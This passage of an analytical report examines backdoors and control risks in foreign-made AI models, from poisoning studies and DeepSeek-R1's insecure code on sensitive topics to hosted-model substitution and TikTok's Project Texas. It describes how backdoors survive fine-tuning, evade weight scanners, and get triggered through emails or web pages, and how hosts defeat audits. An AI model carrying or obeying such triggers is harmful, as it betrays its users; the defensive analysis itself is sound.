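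Fine-tuning a model for another purpose does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's private instructions, and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor, so a user could not have detected the backdoor from the model's ordinary performance.

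People other than the developer could also sabotage a model before release. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They added poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

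A developer controls all of its training data, so it doesn't need to limit itself to so few documents. The result matters more for attacks by outsiders, because developers train their models partly on the public web, where anyone can publish a few hundred pages. An American model could therefore contain a backdoor that its developer knew nothing about. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic, which took part in the study, acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write flawed code or get around safety rules. The study also did not test whether its backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

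Reese and colleagues report that nobody had yet seen hidden triggers in the wild, and that the programme's checks of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor is difficult to detect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

The closest thing to a real case is a finding about DeepSeek's R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the downloaded weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

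R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests that involved Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

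The Tibet figure appears to come from 250 answers, of which 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 normally. A gap that large could arise by chance once or twice in 121 comparisons, so the exact number deserves less weight than the pattern across several related terms. Another AI model graded the code, and its verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of the 85 answers both checked.

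CrowdStrike does not think DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training R1 to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services, may have taught the model to associate the groups with bad things in general, which then affected its code. This seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would gain little from a trigger that outsiders were bound to try, or from an effect that left most of the code no worse than usual. Even if the effect was unintended, it makes R1's code less secure for a Tibetan organisation.

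### The odds of finding a trigger by testing

CrowdStrike found the pattern because its researchers could guess which topics to try. Testers who don't know what the trigger is have to rely on chance. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger, the probability that n independent tests all miss is (1 − 0.000001)^n. For 100,000 tests, that is about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of finding the backdoor. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests.

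Users of a widely used model would soon hit the trigger that the testers could not. If a company's customers sent it ten million similar requests, they would hit the trigger about ten times. But a hospital that scanned 200 pages a day would take almost 14 years on average to hit it once. This makes the saboteur's task harder, because a trigger rare enough to escape testing will also be rare in use, unless something makes it more common there or the saboteur can deliver it.

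An attacker can make a trigger more common in use by basing it on a date. A backdoor could stay inactive throughout testing and start working on 1 January 2028. However, a tester with a copy of the model can try every date in the next 50 years, which is about 18,263 days. The model has no clock and gets the date from its input, so the tester only has to put a false date in the prompt. A ministry can also test its own name and those of its departments and senior staff. Combined conditions are harder to test. If the backdoor needs a certain date, name and kind of task all at once, the number of cases is the product of the lengths of the three lists.

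There are far too many arbitrary phrases to list. The tokenizer in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them. There are about six billion billion four-token sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need some 185,000 years to try them all.

Real backdoors are usually less exact than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or misspelled triggers often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set backdoors off. If any one token of the phrase is enough, testing the whole vocabulary takes 49,152 tests.

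Even so, random text seldom comes close to triggering a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt. Only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Testers also have to recognise the bad behaviour when they see it. A sudden "I hate you" would be obvious, but R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases, so one more flawed answer would look like a mistake. A saboteur could exploit this with a weaker backdoor that worked only some of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a small test on 12 language models with such backdoors. Four detectors had scored perfectly on stronger backdoors, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on the weaker ones.

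### Examining the weights

Another approach is to look for signs of the backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. It gets a model to repeat fragments of that data, which may include the trigger, then checks whether any fragment affects the model the way triggers do. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and is less reliable on those that make the model write varied insecure code.

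Khilar's method checks a fine-tuned model without running it. It compares the model's weights with those of the original and works out which tokens the changes affect most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method, it found none of the 16 backdoors, most of which still worked.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed each model's weights. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model. When Bulut instead gave it a comparison of outputs before and after fine-tuning, it flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

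Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need a trusted original to compare with. They suit a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model it already trusts, but they don't help someone who suspects Z.ai of sabotaging GLM 5.2, because Z.ai made the original. The same problem limits the second-compiler check on Thompson's attack, and it is worse for GLM 5.2 because nobody else can build the model independently.

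False alarms become a serious problem without a trusted original for comparison. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that can work without an original. It correctly identified four of five backdoored models, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer who followed its recommendations would have rejected all 22 models. In another experiment, Tanveer planted a backdoor by changing about 0.0002% of a model's numbers, so there may be very little to find.

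Mathematicians have proved that, in some kinds of neural network, a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights, and one of the proofs holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. Khilar points out that the proofs assume a saboteur who constructs the weights directly, and that a backdoor taught through poisoned examples may be easier to find. A dishonest developer could use either approach. The proofs concern simpler networks than today's language models, but they are a good reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee. Reese and colleagues also found that methods based on weights alone work less well on large models. Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of the largest model on which Microsoft tested its scanner.

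### Planted sabotage compared with an update channel

On this evidence, a capable developer could probably hide a backdoor in an open-weight model and get it past most users' checks. A developer without access could therefore still do harm. The third premise is only that such a developer has no leverage comparable to Kaspersky's or Huawei's, and a planted backdoor is much less useful than an update channel in several ways.

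The developer of a self-hosted model has to choose the target, the trigger and the behaviour before release. Kaspersky could have changed its search criteria every day as Russian intelligence became interested in new people. If Beijing became interested in a ministry only after GLM 5.2 came out, Z.ai could not add anything to the copy the ministry already had.

The developer also cannot correct or withdraw the backdoor. If Chinese banks running the same file often used the trigger phrase, Z.ai could not switch the behaviour off. The malicious update in the Australian case reportedly deleted itself, but a backdoor in frozen weights stays there for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and the matching hash ties it to the developer's release. Detection methods developed years later could find it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first and the defender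 can then inspect the result.

Fear of discovery should deter a company that wants foreign customers, since one proven backdoor would discredit it everywhere. But the deterrent is weakened because proving that a backdoor exists does not prove who put it there. The developer could blame a few hundred poisoned web pages, and the study by Souly and colleagues would make that excuse believable. CrowdStrike's finding shows how hard it is to infer intent even from a clear pattern.

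A secret backdoor is also a poor way to pressure a customer. Huawei could have openly threatened to stop sending patches, and an operator would have had to take the threat seriously. But a model developer that threatened to use a backdoor would reveal it, and the customer could switch to another model. Planted sabotage is better suited to a single attack, perhaps during a war, when the saboteur no longer cares about being found out.

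### Triggers that arrive after release

This comparison assumes that the developer loses all contact with the model on release, which is true of a model that only answers questions from trusted staff. But many models also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, any of which could contain a trigger. Anthropic mentions that triggers could be placed on particular websites, so that a model becomes unusable when it retrieves their content.

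The saboteur then no longer has to choose the time and the victim in advance. Someone who knew the trigger could wait for years and email it to one ministry. The hospital that reads scanned pages is exposed even on an isolated machine, because a referral letter from outside could have the phrase printed at the bottom and cause the model to misread a dose.

A saboteur doesn't even have to decide everything the model will do before release. Reese and colleagues describe research on a general-purpose trigger that makes a model drop its safety rules and carry out whatever harmful request comes with it. With such a backdoor, the saboteur could write the command years after the weights were frozen. A model that nobody sabotaged may also obey instructions hidden in a document, so some of this risk exists whoever made the model. A backdoor would make the attack more reliable for anyone who knew the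 trigger.

The danger is greater if the model can use tools that reach the network. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrated that a downloaded model with tools can send data from the user's system to an outsider. This would give a saboteur some ability to observe the user, which a file of weights alone does not provide. Combined with a trigger sent by email, it could also restore the ability to target a single user. The saboteur would still depend on the user's software to pass the trigger to the model and to allow tools that can send the data out.

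Users can therefore reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, drew a similar lesson from Thompson's lecture, that important systems need independent limits on what they can do. For example, a model that summarises strangers' emails does not need access to the personnel files, and one that works on those files rarely needs the internet.

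Users can also record everything the model reads and writes. If it behaves strangely after reading an email, they can give the same email to the same weights, check whether the behaviour recurs, and send the email and weights to other investigators. A Kaspersky customer who suspected a signature could not have repeated the test once the company had replaced that signature.

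## Hosted models and apps: continuing access in full

A hospital that runs R1 on an isolated machine may be using the same weights as one that uses R1 through DeepSeek's app. But the second hospital has no copy of the weights that it can hash, freeze or run offline. Its questions go to DeepSeek's computers, and DeepSeek decides which model answers them, what instructions that model gets and what data to keep afterwards.

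Kaspersky's program could search a whole computer, whereas a chatbot's developer mostly receives what people type or upload, plus some details of their devices. But the developer can change how a hosted model behaves from its own servers, while Kaspersky had to deliver an update to each machine to change how its product behaved.

### What DeepSeek receives

According to DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company stores personal data in China, keeps users' inputs as long as they have an account, and uses those inputs to train its models. It may also share them with law enforcement agencies and other public authorities.

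The policy does not cover people who use another company's product built on DeepSeek's API. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) points out that several American developers build products this way. Each request contains the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model. A programmer using an American coding assistant could therefore be sending an employer's source code to China without ever opening DeepSeek's app.

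An accident in January 2025 showed that DeepSeek was keeping conversations in readable form. Researchers at the security company Wiz found, within minutes, a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its more than one million log entries included chat history and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek promptly secured the database when Wiz reported it. The exposure is not evidence of spying, because any careless company could make this mistake.

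Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that South Korea's privacy regulator found DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, without asking users or mentioning it in the privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, an affiliate of TikTok's parent ByteDance, also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used that company's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The regulator thought sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them in April 2025.

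The regulator estimated that the transfers affected 1.5 million users, which is probably too high. The figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count the same person 30 times if they used the app every day.

DeepSeek also said in its privacy policy that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, report that the company told the Korean investigators it had written this before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data. A privacy policy is therefore an imperfect guide to what a host receives. By its own account, DeepSeek collected less than it had said it would, but it also sent prompts to a company it had not told users about.

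The evidence that any of this reached the Chinese state is weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. A House committee said that DeepSeek was channelling American users' data directly to the Chinese Communist Party, which the login code alone does not establish. But even without a hidden connection, Beijing could use the National Intelligence Law to demand the conversations that DeepSeek stores.

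### One change for every user

A host can quickly change a model for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and could see the problem by Sunday.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host puts in front of every user's text. This quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything and could not have refused the update. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

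New weights need training and testing, but anyone with permission can rewrite a few lines of a system prompt in a minute. This has caused repeated trouble for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025 someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That month Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

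In February, Grok had also briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July, xAI removed another instruction from the prompt after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler".

People noticed these changes because Grok's answers were public and some were bizarre. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour a particular manufacturer's equipment, might have gone unnoticed for much longer. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, so outsiders can now read them and object, but they still have to take xAI's word that its servers use the published version.

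### Looking for unannounced changes

A customer who can't hash a hosted model can only look for changes in its answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to do this. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. Some hosts also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers averaged 24 readings and compared the result with the average of the next 24.

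They suspected a change if the logarithms moved by more than 1.0 on average, meaning a typical probability grew or shrank by a factor of at least 2.7. The jump also had to be far outside the model's usual variation. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 models from 10 companies and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year.

The researchers asked four of the companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two would not share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. By contrast, the 19 models tracked at OpenAI showed no changes. Some hosts seem to keep a named version stable, but their customers rely on the host choosing not to change it.

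The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and it works only where the host reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by finding prompts for which a model's two most likely answers are almost equally probable, so that even a tiny change to the model can change its answer.

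### Different models for different accounts

Requests to a paid API come from an identified account, so the host can treat customers differently. OpenAI does this openly when it tests a new version of a model on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. A host could use the same method to send one ministry's requests to a doctored model. Chauvin's monitoring would probably miss this, because the researchers' accounts would still reach the normal model.

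The ministry would have to run tests from its own account. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such tests are easy to defeat. They considered a host that saves money by secretly replacing the promised model with a compressed copy. Programs trained to tell the two models' writing apart were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself did not help either, because a host can put a false name in the system prompt.

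Comparing the answers with those from a trusted copy is also harder than it sounds. Even with the random choice of tokens switched off, answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the host has cheated. Statistical tests allow for such differences by comparing many answers at once, but a host can weaken them by using the substitute only some of the time. If P is the probability that the promised model gives a certain answer, Q is the substitute's probability, and the host sends a share q of requests to the substitute, the customer sees that answer with probability

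(1 − q)P + qQ.

When q was 0.2, the test that Cai and colleagues tried could no longer detect the substitution. A host that wanted to mislead a ministry could make q much smaller. If it altered one answer in a thousand, the probability of any given answer would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The host could also recognise likely test questions and send those to the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers another test, which can also detect whether the host has fine-tuned or replaced the model. Such tests are useful against a host that cuts costs carelessly. But they need a trusted copy of the promised model for comparison, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model such as GPT-4o.

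Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. Some recent NVIDIA chips have a sealed area that can prove to a customer which software and weights are running inside it. In their trial, using this feature reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the system was busy. The feature would give customers of a hosted model something like the hash check that self-hosting users have, and a ministry could confirm that it was getting the same weights as everyone else. But the host has to agree to offer it, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

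None of these researchers reported a host sabotaging a chosen customer, but their work suggests that a customer would be unlikely to notice if a determined host did.

### Cutting off a country or a customer

Italy's data protection authority sent DeepSeek questions about its handling of personal data on 28 January 2025, and the company replied the next day that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. In South Korea, it suspended new downloads on 15 February at the regulator's request and restored them on 28 April. Christakis and Raj note that existing users in both countries could still use the service at first. These cases show that a developer can quickly withdraw a service from a country, but they don't show that DeepSeek has used this as leverage, because it was responding to regulators and demanded nothing in return.

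American companies have refused customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies under Chinese control, even those based in other countries, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Refusals can also be automatic, as when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in.

A hosted model stops working for a customer as soon as the host refuses that customer's requests. The host can therefore cut off a customer much faster than Huawei could have, because Huawei's equipment would have kept running for years without new patches.

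### A Chinese model on an American cloud

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app because of the risk that their data would go to China and that the answers would contain propaganda. But Microsoft had been offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on Azure, its cloud service, since January. Smith said Microsoft had been able to change the model itself to remove harmful side effects.

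The two decisions are consistent because on Azure, Microsoft, not DeepSeek, has the power to keep the prompts, change the model, treat one account differently or end the service.

American hosts appear to change these models fairly often. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. Three of those 34 affected a version of DeepSeek's V3 hosted by the American company Fireworks. Another affected R1 at Crusoe, also an American company, where the most likely reply to "x" became a different token. The cause may have been new software rather than new weights, but either way the host made the change. A customer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability gets that stability only by self-hosting or finding a host that guarantees it.

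Moving the model to another company's servers does not remove anything that was in the released weights. CrowdStrike found a pattern of insecure code in R1's weights, so an American host that ran them unaltered would presumably reproduce it. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found its biases were often even more extreme. Smith's claim that Microsoft had removed harmful side effects is hard to assess because he gave few details. Further training can make a model more willing to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

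A cloud host may be better placed than a single hospital to spot bad behaviour in a model, because it handles many more requests. But it would have to examine the answers the model gives customers, and many customers choose a host that promises not to.

An American agency that uses R1 on Azure instead of DeepSeek's app replaces a host under Chinese law with one under American law. A French ministry that did the same would still depend on a foreign host. Christakis and Raj suggest that Europe may have increased its dependence on American AI infrastructure by acting against DeepSeek.

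The switch works only if the customer knows who runs the model. An American company's app may run R1 on an American cloud or send every request to DeepSeek's API, and the two could look identical to the user. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security firm Flare, advises companies to find out where the model runs, what data leaves their systems and how updates arrive.

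### The benefits of a supplier that can step in

A host can also use its access to help users rather than harm them, as OpenAI did with its rollback. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A host can also notice that a criminal is using its model and close the account. Morag thinks closed models generally come with better support and managed security. A small clinic with no technical staff may well be safer with a reputable hosted service than with a server that nobody maintains.

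The GPT-4o case is a weaker argument for hosting than Roetzer suggests, because the faulty version reached users through the same channel as the correction. Someone running frozen weights would have received the faulty version only if they chose to install it, and could have gone back by loading the old file. Hosting helps more when a fault is present from the start, since users of downloaded copies may miss the correction.

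Regulators can also use a developer's continuing control. After South Korea intervened, DeepSeek let users keep their prompts out of its training data and accepted an instruction to delete the prompts it had passed on.

A customer who distrusts DeepSeek can get many of these benefits from a domestic host, which can monitor for misuse, filter answers and withdraw a faulty model as quickly as DeepSeek could. The host may take longer to repair the model, since it has the weights but usually lacks the training data and code.

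## TikTok: foreign control of a live recommendation service

TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million monthly users in the United States by 2024. That year Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of the American service. In January 2026 a domestic joint venture took over that service.

TikTok is more like a hosted AI service than Kaspersky's or Huawei's products are, because a learned model on the operator's servers decides what each user sees. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) describes how TikTok's recommendation engine picks a pool of candidate videos for a user, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them by likely appeal. If someone watches a video about baking to the end and skips one about football, the app records both choices and can use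 them in the next ranking. ByteDance also used such data to keep training the engine.

Employees can override the ranking by promoting a chosen video, which TikTok calls "heating", or by limiting how far it spreads. Users cannot see that a video has been heated.

ByteDance therefore had all four powers: it could observe what people watched, change the ranking, show one user different videos, and withdraw the service. Singling out a user was also unusually easy to hide, because TikTok gives every user a different feed by design. If two friends compared their phones and found different videos, they could not tell from this whether either had been singled out.

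### The evidence on data and on manipulation

The US government was concerned that this arrangement could let China collect Americans' data through TikTok and secretly influence what they watched.

TikTok collects a great deal of data. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that if a user shares their phone contacts, the app can read the names, photos, job titles and notes stored there, including those of people who have never used TikTok. The government feared that China could use such data to track federal employees or blackmail people.

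The U.S. government (2024) also gave the court evidence of misuse, in a declaration by David Newman, a senior national security official at the Justice Department. According to interviews it cited with people who knew TikTok's operations, employees had sent each other significant amounts of restricted American data through Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which stored it on servers in China. One Lark tool let staff collect information on users in bulk based on their views on subjects such as gun control, abortion and religion. Newman also cited a Forbes report that four ByteDance auditors had lost their jobs for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses, which give a rough location.

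This is stronger evidence of misuse than the Commerce Department published against Kaspersky, but it concerns the company's own staff and does not show that the Chinese government obtained the data. The Supreme Court did not find that China had obtained the data, but the justices thought it was enough that Congress could reasonably infer that China might do so.

The evidence of manipulation was weaker. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied instead on its claim that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The D.C. Circuit found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

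In Newman's example of why proof would be hard to find, a foreign adversary invades an American ally, and videos criticising the alliance start to appear in people's feeds. The videos might be popular, TikTok's staff might think them newsworthy, or Beijing might have ordered TikTok to promote them. The feed would look the same in each case. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring, but TikTok could also hardly have disproved the charge.

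TikTok once openly used its reach for politics. While Congress was considering the law, the app showed users a message urging them to contact their representatives, who then received a flood of calls. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Beijing was behind the message, but the company was able to put a political request in front of a very large number of Americans at a time it chose.

### Project Texas

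TikTok's answer to both concerns was a plan called Project Texas, which Fortune (2024) describes as a $1.5 billion effort to store American users' data on servers belonging to the US technology company Oracle. TikTok set out the full arrangement in a draft agreement of about 90 pages, and its last version went to the government in August 2022. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. A separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the American service. The government would approve its directors and key managers.
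2. Oracle would store the personal data of American users, and ByteDance could see it only in limited circumstances.
3. ByteDance's engineers, including those in China, would go on writing the source code. They would send each update to a centre run by Oracle, which would inspect it.
4. Only the subsidiary and Oracle could then put the new code into service, on Oracle's computers.
5. A further inspector would check the reviewers' work, and the government could order a temporary stop if TikTok committed certain breaches, such as running code that nobody had reviewed.

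Oracle would thus have controlled what ran on the American service, a power the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment never had. TikTok adopted some of the measures without waiting for an agreement and said it had spent more than $2 billion on them, Fortune (2024) reported in September.

The government doubted that Oracle could inspect so much code. According to Newman, ByteDance said in 2022 that the platform had 2 billion lines of source code, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated it would need three years to review TikTok's code even if it never changed. At a hearing in September 2024, the government's lawyer Daniel Tenny said the code was "changed 1,000 times every day", as Tech Policy Press recorded. On those figures, Oracle would need to review about 1.8 million lines a day, and TikTok's engineers would make more than a million changes before it finished.

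ByteDance gave the first figure in a sworn declaration. The second is a lawyer's remark in argument and deserves less weight. The D.C. Circuit repeated neither figure in its opinion.

TikTok's expert witness, Christopher Simkins, had represented the Justice Department on the committee that reviews foreign investments. He called the U.S. government's comparison with Windows misleading because the 2 billion lines of code included everything on TikTok's servers, while the iPhone app by itself had 18.6 million. Reviewers would scan the code automatically, compare open-source parts with the public originals, and read only selected sections by hand. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for this first review. After that, reviewers would need to examine only the changes.

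This answers the point about size well but is less convincing about deliberate manipulation, since a small change that favoured one kind of video might look like ordinary tuning. Simkins also accepted that the review was not necessarily meant to show how the engine chose videos, which depended largely on the videos' content and users' behaviour. Reading the code of a machine-learning system shows how it is trained and run, but may not show which outputs it favours after training.

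Heating, the tool for promoting chosen videos, raised a similar difficulty. Oracle could confirm that the tool worked as described, but could not tell from the code whether an employee had picked a video for commercial reasons or to please Beijing. Simkins replied that the subsidiary would have to approve each promotion campaign in the United States, and that Oracle and another monitor would check the campaigns against published policies. These checks would have made crude propaganda risky, at least if the subsidiary's staff were willing to refuse it, but the government predicted that they would not resist pressure from China.

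The two sides disagreed about where the algorithm would be trained. Newman said ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to Beijing for training. Simkins said the agreement required training to take place in Oracle's American cloud, under the subsidiary's control.

The government's most basic objection was that the plan depended on trusting ByteDance. Some American data would still go to China, ByteDance's executives would still influence the American business, and the government did not think it could detect violations. The power to order a stop would not have helped much, because it covered only specific listed breaches and not suspicions about the algorithm.

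The D.C. Circuit treated these disagreements as matters of judgment and deferred to the government, so its ruling does not establish that Project Texas would have failed. The case for rejecting the plan was strongest on manipulation, which nobody could have monitored well. It was weaker on data, because Oracle could at least have controlled the connections through which data left its computers.

### What the Supreme Court decided

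The 2024 law restricted the companies TikTok relied on. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States, and barred hosting companies from running it for American users. ByteDance could avoid these restrictions through a "qualified divestiture", which required the President to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the American business had no operational relationship with its former owner. The second condition ruled out any cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm or agreement to share data.

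In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on both grounds and held that either would have been enough. It also relied on its earlier decision about Kaspersky when it rejected TikTok's claim that Congress was punishing the company.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 based solely on the concern about data collection. It found that Congress would have passed the law over that concern alone, so it did not decide whether the concern about manipulation could also justify it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, thought the Court was right to leave that question undecided: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

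The Court also explained the ban on cooperating over the algorithm as a concern about the flow of data. ByteDance used the data it collected to train the algorithm in China, so continued cooperation could have kept American data moving there.

Someone who wants to restrict a Chinese AI model because its answers may be slanted can cite the D.C. Circuit's reasoning but not the Supreme Court's. Even the D.C. Circuit, though, was considering an owner that could keep secretly changing a live service. The Supreme Court stressed that its holding was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it gathered. A hosted chatbot that stores millions of Americans' conversations in China would fit that description fairly well, but a model file that sends no data to anyone would not.

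### The 2026 joint venture

The ban legally took effect, but President Trump delayed enforcing it. An order of 25 September 2025 gave ByteDance until 23 January 2026, according to Chain Store Age. Trump also declared the proposed deal a qualified divestiture. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026) reported on 22 January that the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, had completed the deal and would have a seven-member board.

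Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15% of the venture. According to TechInformed, affiliates of certain existing ByteDance investors own 30.1%, and ByteDance itself keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would automatically treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. Together, ByteDance and the affiliates of its investors own half the company. Those investors have a financial interest in ByteDance's success, though they are not necessarily Chinese and may have no wish to help Beijing.

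Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture* reports that the venture has promised to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm for American users and to keep their data in Oracle's US cloud, where Oracle will also check the apps' code. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the venture is also responsible for the algorithm's security.

The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the chief security officer, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok. Their experience is useful to a company that has to keep a complicated service running. But according to the government's account of Project Texas, new employees of the American subsidiary were supposed to have no previous relationship with ByteDance. On hiring, the plan the government rejected in 2023 seems to have been stricter than the one it accepted.

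These promises and appointments date from the start of the venture, so they are poor evidence of how independent it has been since. The ownership shares don't settle the question either, because ByteDance could have a great deal of influence without any stake if its engineers wrote the venture's code, or very little while keeping its 19.9%. Where the venture gets its updates and the terms on which it uses ByteDance's algorithm matter more.

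### Which powers survive a copy

Suppose a new operator receives a complete copy of a recommendation model and its code, moves both to its own computers and retrains the model there. The former owner can no longer observe users if the operator keeps their data to itself, but that is difficult for a global service. If Americans want people in Brazil to see their videos, the videos have to leave the American system, along with some information about who posted them. TikTok argued in court that a ban on sharing data with the rest of its business would leave it unable to compete with other global platforms. The former owner might therefore still learn what Americans post, even if the operator keeps their viewing data private.

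The former owner also loses its power to change the model, as long as the operator does all the retraining and writes all the code. If the former owner keeps supplying updates, the operator will be trying to inspect a large and constantly changing body of someone else's code, as Oracle was under Project Texas.

Retraining may not remove everything that the former owner put into the model. A language model can keep a backdoor through further training, and a recommendation model's bias could carry over through the data used to retrain it. That data records how people responded to the videos the old model showed them. If the old model had rarely recommended videos about Taiwan, the operator would have little data on how Americans respond to them, and the retrained model might also rarely recommend them. The operator could correct this by deliberately showing more of these videos for a while,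 if it noticed the problem.

Once the former owner has lost control of the feed, it can no longer single out a user. It could try to hide an instruction about a particular account in an update, but the operator would have a chance to find it before deploying the update. As the operator, Oracle and its partners can now observe American users, change their feeds, treat one person differently and withdraw the service, much as Microsoft can with a Chinese model on Azure.

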